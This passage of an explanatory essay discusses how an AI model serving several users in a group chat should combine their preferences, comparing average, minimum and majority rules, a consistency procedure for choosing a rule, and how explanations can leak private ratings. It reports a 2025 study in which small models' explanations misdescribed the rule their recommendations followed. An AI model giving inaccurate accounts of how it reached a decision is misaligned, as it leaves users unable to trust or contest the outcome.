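The order of messages could have a similar effect, since the chat interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested put all users' messages into one "user" role. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found that when one message contained two conflicting instructions, 14 open-weight models followed the first in 72 to 95 per cent of cases. They were not studying rival users, but models might also favour the person whose wishes come first in a combined message.

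These tests measure whether a model follows a policy set by someone else. Yang and colleagues leave the general problem of weighing preferences to future work. They don't recommend ranking users by seniority, which could reinforce existing power inequalities. They think authority should come from an explicit policy based on ownership, delegation or consent, and that users should be able to contest the assistant's decisions.

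### Who should choose the rule

If nobody names a rule, the developer's training influences the choice, whether or not the developer intended it to. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats an AI system as a function that turns stakeholders' stated preferences into an outcome, and does not count the company that controls the system as a stakeholder. Du's results show that keeping the company out is hard in practice, because the company's model still determines how to combine the preferences unless someone tells it not to.

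If the assistant lets the users choose the rule, they can still end up arguing about the restaurant. In the example, the first user rates C at 1 and D at 4, and the second rates C at 9 and D at 4. Once the assistant has explained that the average rule leads to C and the minimum rule to D, the first user has a reason to argue for the minimum rule and the second for the average.

Du's requests also came from one person on behalf of two. Whether that person chooses the rule or delegates the choice, the other has no say. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, avoid unnecessary questions in simple tasks, and respect users' right to make decisions within their own purview. A shared dinner is within both friends' purview, so the one typing can't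 settle the rule alone.

If the users agreed on a rule before giving their ratings, they would have less reason to argue for a favourite outcome, especially if the rule applied to many decisions. If each user is equally likely to lose out, Harsanyi's argument from equal chances supports the average rule. Someone who usually disagrees with the rest of the group has good reason to insist on turn-taking or the minimum rule instead. A majority vote on the rule would not protect that person, because the majority could vote for majority rule.

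Users could record such an agreement in ChatGPT's group chats, because each group could write its own instructions for how ChatGPT should respond, as OpenAI's *Group chats in ChatGPT* explained. Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) reported that OpenAI was piloting group chats of up to 20 users in four markets. A reporter testing the feature for TechRadar's *ChatGPT enters the group chat globally* had ChatGPT help several people choose a film and called it "a neutral third party". Even an assistant with no favourite film needs some way to weigh one person's wishes against another's. According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody has been able to create a new group chat since 9 July 2026, though the company still wants ChatGPT to become more collaborative.

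With many users, a formal procedure could pick the rule. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* that this makes it harder for a powerful participant to change the rules for their own benefit. Their method randomly divides the users into two groups, applies each candidate rule to both, and picks the rule whose two results differ least on average. The idea is that a good rule should give much the same answer if someone repeated the survey with different people.

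The example of the ten users who chose between P, Q and R shows what this criterion rewards. Suppose the procedure divides them into two groups of five and compares only each group's winner. This is a simplification, because the full method compares whole rankings.

| Rule | Winner for all ten | How often the two groups agree |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | R | never |
| Average | P | never |
| Minimum | Q | five times in six |
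| Majority contests | P | five times in six |

Under the maximum rule, the group that contains R's one keen supporter always picks R, and the other group always picks P. The average rule does no better, because P's lead over Q is so narrow that one group always favours Q. The minimum rule and majority contests tie as the most consistent, yet they pick different winners, and three of the ten users much prefer Q to P. Testing for consistency can therefore eliminate a rule that depends on one person's score, but it doesn't determine how much protection a minority should have, since a rule that reliably ignores a minority would pass easily. The test is also of little use for two friends, because it would mostly compare one friend's ratings with the other's.

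### What to tell the users

There is a good case for telling users which rule an assistant applied, because they can't object to a rule if they don't know it decided the outcome. In a case like the example, the assistant can explain in one sentence that C has the higher total, while D avoids a very low rating for either person. It would need to stop and ask only when plausible rules disagree and the users have not already agreed on one.

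The assistant's explanation of its choice may be wrong, however. In a 2025 test of four small models on 1,500 invented groups, Waterschoot and colleagues asked each model to recommend ten items and explain how it had chosen them. With 25 items to choose from, Gemma 3's lists were closest to the maximum rule's, but 74 per cent of its explanations mentioned averaging. Llama 3.1's lists were closest to the average rule's, but 76 per cent of its explanations relied on vague popularity, such as choosing items that the group liked. It is safer to choose the rule first, calculate the result with ordinary code and then report that rule. Du's models followed a named rule perfectly, but only for two users and five options, and Du notes that earlier work found that performance depends on the group's complexity.

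An explanation can also reveal what another user said in private. The first user gave C a 1, so if the assistant tells them that C won with an average of 5, they can work out that the other user gave it a 9. Naming the rule without the numbers reveals less, but the first user can still deduce that the other rated C at least 3 points above D, because otherwise D would have had the higher total. Users who know the rule can also exaggerate their ratings more effectively. Before users rate anything, an assistant that keeps ratings private should therefore tell them which rule it will use and what the others may be able to infer from the result.
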